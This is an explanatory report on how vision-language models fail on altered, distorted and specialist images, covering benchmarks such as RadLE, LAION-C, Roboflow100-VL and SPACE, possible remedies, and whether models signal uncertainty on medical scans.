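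Models may miss these changes because their training rewards the likely answer. Dogs in ordinary photographs nearly always have four legs, so a model trained on them can usually answer "four" correctly without counting. If this explanation is right, a model with different training should do better, even if it is no larger.

Training models to point at objects by giving their coordinates seems to help, though not on every kind of picture. Vo and colleagues found that three open models trained this way averaged 36%, compared with 14% for four other open models. The smallest of the three, Moondream-2B, has only 2 billion parameters but scored 74% on the animal images. It scored zero on the patterned grids.

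However, these models differ in more than their training. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same number of pictures, include altered objects in only one copy's training set, and then test both copies on kinds of objects that were not altered in either set.

Model size alone has no consistent effect. In the two open families that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger model gave the expected wrong answer more often. In most of the newer families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models were more accurate and less biased. A larger model may have both stronger learned associations and better vision, and training could determine which matters more.

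### Which remedies work?

Several simple remedies have small effects on accuracy with altered pictures:

| Remedy | Models | Change in accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising image size from 384 to 1,152 pixels | Five leading models of 2025 | +2.9 points | Vo and colleagues |
| Access to zooming and cropping tools | o4-mini | +1.9 points | Vo and colleagues |
| Two worked examples, animals only | GPT-4.1 | +15.8 points | Vo and colleagues |
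| Two worked examples, animals only | o4-mini | +1.7 points | Vo and colleagues |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 models, 2025–2026 | +4.3 points | Alzahrani and colleagues |

In Vo and colleagues' test, o4-mini could write code to crop or enlarge a picture, but it used these tools on only 30% of questions. When it did, its average accuracy was 52%, compared with 25% overall. The model chose when to use tools and may have chosen easier pictures, so using them every time wouldn't necessarily double its score. On the animal questions, it used tools 40% of the time and got only 8% of those questions right.

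In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) supplied the crops and enlargements themselves instead of leaving the choice to the models. They also made the test harder by reminding the models of the usual fact before each question. Without any help, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. Crops and enlargements improved the results of both closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made their results worse.

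When cropping an image helps, it may be because the crop enlarges the important part or because it removes the surroundings that identify the subject. Removing the surroundings seems to matter more, since higher resolution has a small effect and removing the background has a large one. Even an agent that could crop its own pictures would have no reason to do so if it were already confident that the puma has four legs.

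Training on altered pictures might teach a model to check what an image shows, if ordinary photographs have taught it not to count. The closest measured evidence is the better performance of models that point to objects, but that came from training them to locate objects, not from altered pictures. Pointing helps because the model has to produce a position for every leg. Molmo-72B was right on 90% of the animal pictures where it pointed before answering. But the two Molmo models pointed on only about half of all questions, and did so more often when the prompt used "count" instead of "how many".

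Producing enough altered pictures is also difficult, because image generators have similar biases. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Reviewers for *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* accepted only 36% of the pictures with an altered count, compared with 89% of those with an altered colour, though they rejected some pictures only for being ambiguous or of poor quality. A developer who skipped this check could label four-ringed logos as having five rings, and so train the model to rely even less on the picture.

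## How well do models read unfamiliar kinds of image?

Frontier models are good at recognizing everyday things in distorted pictures, but they have done worse than people at reading difficult medical scans and solving spatial puzzles. By mid-2026 the most accurate model nearly matched radiologists on a set of hard cases, but models still scored lower than radiologists when confident mistakes counted against them.

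The pictures of altered animals were ordinary except for one detail, whereas medical scans and factory inspection photographs may be rare in a model's training data.

### Distorted and stylised photographs

Early tests of unfamiliar images started from ImageNet, a curated collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C added blur and noise, ImageNet-R collected paintings, sculptures and other renderings of the same objects, and ObjectNet showed household objects from odd angles. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did much worse on all three than on ordinary photographs. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures later closed much of the gap. But the web also contains many paintings and objects at odd angles, so exposure to similar images may explain the better scores on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and it may also explain those on ImageNet-C.

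LAION-C, the test that Li and colleagues built in response, has six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. The task is to put the main object into one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or chair, so guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose. These are the percentages correct:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
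|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 51 | 58 | 43 | 35 |
| Redrawn in short vertical lines | 44 | 55 | 45 | 37 |
| Digital glitches | 71 | 79 | 65 | 46 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53 | 63 | 80 | 84 |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34 | 40 | 54 | 61 |
| Covered with small image patches | 29 | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| **Average** | **47** | **55** | **54** | **50** |

Both vision-language models beat the average person. The best specialised classifier scored 67.5% and beat everyone. People did better than the models when the distortion broke up an object's outline, but worse when it changed the brightness or covered the object.

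The models may have got some answers right without recognising the object. At the strongest setting, the image patches hid about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models used what remained of the background. People might also have done better with more time. But GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher. A strange appearance therefore doesn't by itself seem to put models at a disadvantage to people in naming everyday objects.

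### Three causes of a low score

Results on specialist images are harder to interpret because a model can fail for several reasons. Suppose it misreads a chest X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. The edge of the lung may be a faint line that the model can't detect because it was trained on few X-rays. It may detect the line but fail to link it to a collapsed lung. Or it may identify the collapse but name the wrong lung, because an X-ray normally shows the patient's right side on the left of the picture. These failures come from unfamiliar appearance, missing expert knowledge and weak spatial reasoning respectively, but each would lower an accuracy score by the same amount.

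To separate them, a tester has to change one thing and keep the rest of the task the same. Li and colleagues did this for unfamiliar appearance by training a classifier on pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. The categories were the same and the classifier already recognised the undistorted objects almost perfectly, so most of its earlier mistakes must have come from the unfamiliar distortions. (They warn that the trained classifier probably relied on cues that people wouldn't use.)

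Other tests supply the missing knowledge, or describe the picture in words so the model doesn't have to see it, but few tests of specialist images do either.

### Medical scans

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single clear diagnosis. Qualified radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

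Those results were soon out of date. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025).

RadLE's scores don't separate the three causes, but the 38-point gap between trainees and qualified radiologists suggests that expert knowledge matters a great deal, since both groups look at scans every day. But at least one of GPT-5's failures began with difficulty seeing what was in the image. In a case of appendicitis, it couldn't reliably locate the appendix and eventually diagnosed a different bowel problem. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described its swelling and the inflamed fat around it, and gave the right diagnosis.

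The successor, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases, and 16 models had been tested on it by July 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But on the main score, which also depends on confidence, radiologists earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758.

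A test of radiology agents, *ABRA* (2026), comes closer to isolating vision. In one condition, the agent received the findings and only had to record them or use them to grade a breast scan. In the other, it had to find them itself. These are the scores for the final result, out of 1:

| Model | Marking findings: supplied | Marking findings: own vision | Grading: supplied | Grading: own vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
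| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The agents could evidently operate the software and apply the grading scale, but they couldn't find and mark the abnormalities. This still doesn't show whether they failed because the images looked unfamiliar or because they lacked the relevant knowledge, since an agent given a finding learns both where to look and what it is looking at.

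Training on medical images should help with both, but in one comparison it helped only a little. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models could tell if single slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On slices from patients treated for a brain tumour, Gemma-3-4B had a balanced accuracy of 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%. MedGemma-4B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, reached 61.9%. Both are small models, so a larger one might gain more from the same training.

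Some models that read chest X-rays may hardly use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests this by masking the part of an X-ray that shows the finding and checking whether the answer changes. Many correct answers didn't depend on that part. According to the paper, a system that always answers "yes" can also score higher than a radiologist if every X-ray in the test shows an abnormality. On a balanced set, both radiologists in the study were more accurate than every system.

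### Aerial, industrial and other specialist images

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) assembled 164,149 images for *Roboflow100-VL* from 100 datasets in areas such as aerial photography, manufacturing, medicine and sport. They chose objects that rarely appear in the usual training sets. The model has to draw a box around every object of each named type.

The score, mean average precision (mAP), is out of 100 and rises when a model finds more of the objects, draws fewer false boxes and fits the boxes more tightly. Given only the names of the objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 overall, 8.4 on aerial images, 9.7 on industrial ones and 3.5 on medical ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives the overall score as 5.6.) Nobody appears to have published a human score, so the best available comparison is with small detectors trained separately on each dataset, which scored about 55.

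Robicheaux and colleagues also tried to supply the missing knowledge by giving models a written definition of each object and some example pictures, as a human annotator would get. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 9.2 with definitions and examples, and to 6.1 with definitions alone, which suggests that missing knowledge was not the only problem.

This doesn't rule out missing knowledge, because the model may have been bad at using the guidance. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that training on rigidly worded detection prompts made additional instructions hard to use. Later results support this explanation. *DetPO* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves the prompt. On 20 of the 100 datasets, it raised the score of Qwen3-VL, an open model, by 9.7 points to 21.6 without changing its weights. Gemini 3 Pro reached 26.4 with the same method, compared with 15.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with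 object names alone.

Even 26.4 is well below the 50.1 scored by the winning team in a 2025 competition on the same 20 datasets, using about ten labelled examples of each kind of object. So a few examples can contain much of the information a system needs, but general-purpose models didn't extract it from a prompt.

Newer models find objects much more accurately in other images. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.1% on Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark*. This score isn't comparable with the results above, because the benchmark uses different images and a more lenient measure, which accepts a box that overlaps the correct one by only half. The score is a reason to expect better results on Roboflow100-VL too, but not to assume that the gap has closed.

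### Spatial puzzles and diagrams

Spatial puzzles need little expert knowledge, so they isolate spatial reasoning better. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) introduced SPACE, a test from Apple that presents many tasks both as pictures and as text. A model that does well on the text but badly on the pictures probably has a problem with vision, while one that does badly on both more likely has weak spatial reasoning.

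The 2024 models scored close to chance on several tasks, even when they could see a map of the environment. In 2025, GPT-5 came much closer to the human average on part of the test but still fell short. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that perception is probably the main obstacle, because the best models outscored most people on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were given as text instead of pictures.

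That conclusion may overstate how well models reason. Whoever turns a picture into text has to decide which shapes belong together and which details matter, and those decisions can be much of the puzzle. A text version can also make spatial relations explicit. For example, if each row of a grid becomes a line of letters, the model no longer has to work out which squares line up. A fairer test would also have the model write its own description and then solve the puzzle from that. An error in the description would be a failure of vision.

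Models vary widely in how well they read diagrams. Chartography, a test from the data company Surge AI, uses charts that specialists read at work, such as survival curves from medical trials and flow diagrams. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 46.2%, although it was ahead of Astra in software engineering in September, so skill at text-based work evidently doesn't guarantee skill at reading charts.

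A model could score low on Chartography because it misreads the height of a curve, does not know the conventions of that kind of chart, or makes a mistake when it combines several readings. Giving it the same numbers in a table would remove the first problem, and adding a short guide to the chart would address the second.

Models do much better on some other visual reasoning questions. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which uses real-world samples. Visual reasoning results therefore vary between tests, even for models released within weeks of each other.

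### Do models signal that they are unsure?

If a model admits that it can't read a scan, a radiologist can look at it, but a confident mistake may go unchecked and lead to the wrong treatment. RadLE 2.0 accounts for this by having models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a correct answer earns points that depend on the stated confidence, a wrong answer loses the same number of points, and "I don't know" scores zero.

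If a model has probability p of being right and its stated confidence is worth w points, its expected score is

pw − (1 − p)w = (2p − 1)w

Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that answers every case with full confidence and is right on 60% gets 20% of the available points, while one that is right on 50% and says "I don't know" to the rest gets 50%.

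Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model in the test but didn't have the highest score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising when to hand a case to a radiologist. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Open models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

A weakness of this scoring formula is that whenever p is above one half, a model maximises its expected score by stating full confidence, whether its chance of being right is 55% or 99%. The score rewards a model for identifying which answers are more likely right than wrong, but not for reporting its uncertainty accurately.

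Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested confidence in a way closer to how a hospital might use it, by looking for a threshold above which the hospital could accept a model's answer and below which it would send the scan to a clinician. On 1,206 slices from the brain tumour patients, no threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less for any of the eight models, even though the researchers chose thresholds after seeing the right answers. With a 10% error rate allowed, the hospital could accept Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of the slices, but no other model's answers on more than 2.5%.

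Gemma-4-12B's confidence varied with the answer it gave but not with whether that answer was right. Across patients and healthy volunteers, its confidence averaged 97% when it reported an abnormality and about 90% when it reported none, whether or not it was right. A confidence threshold therefore can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The choice of test subjects can hide this problem. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 96% of slices from healthy volunteers, so a hospital that tested it only on them could accept every answer and still meet the 5% limit. But the model missed 58% of the abnormal slices from patients.

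These are small open models that were given one slice at a time, whereas a radiologist can look through the whole scan. The labels also counted changes caused by treatment as abnormal. Frontier models might do better on the same test, but results from RadLE 2.0 suggest they have a milder form of the same problem.

Recognising that there is no scan to read should be much easier than reading one. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models received a blank image, an unrelated photograph or no image at all, and could choose "none of the above". When asked to grade a breast scan, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma never did. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain these failures, because recognising a blank image doesn't require any.

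High confidence may be a sign that a model is relying less on the image. In the chest X-ray study, models that used the image were less confident, on average, in correct answers that depended on the relevant part of the image than in their other correct answers.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a more encouraging example from a specialised radiology model. When the model was shown Wilhelm Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand, with a question unlike those it normally handles, its confidence fell to 0.76, from 0.80 or more on ordinary cases. The change was in the right direction, but it was small, and the answer was correct anyway. One picture can't establish that confidence falls reliably on unfamiliar images, or far enough to prompt a check.

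People aren't always good at this either. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026) describes an Israeli study in which professionals read difficult X-rays correctly only about 37% of the time, while their confidence stayed at around 80%. Asking a clinician to take over when a model's confidence is low is therefore only a partial safeguard, because the clinician may be confidently wrong about the same cases.
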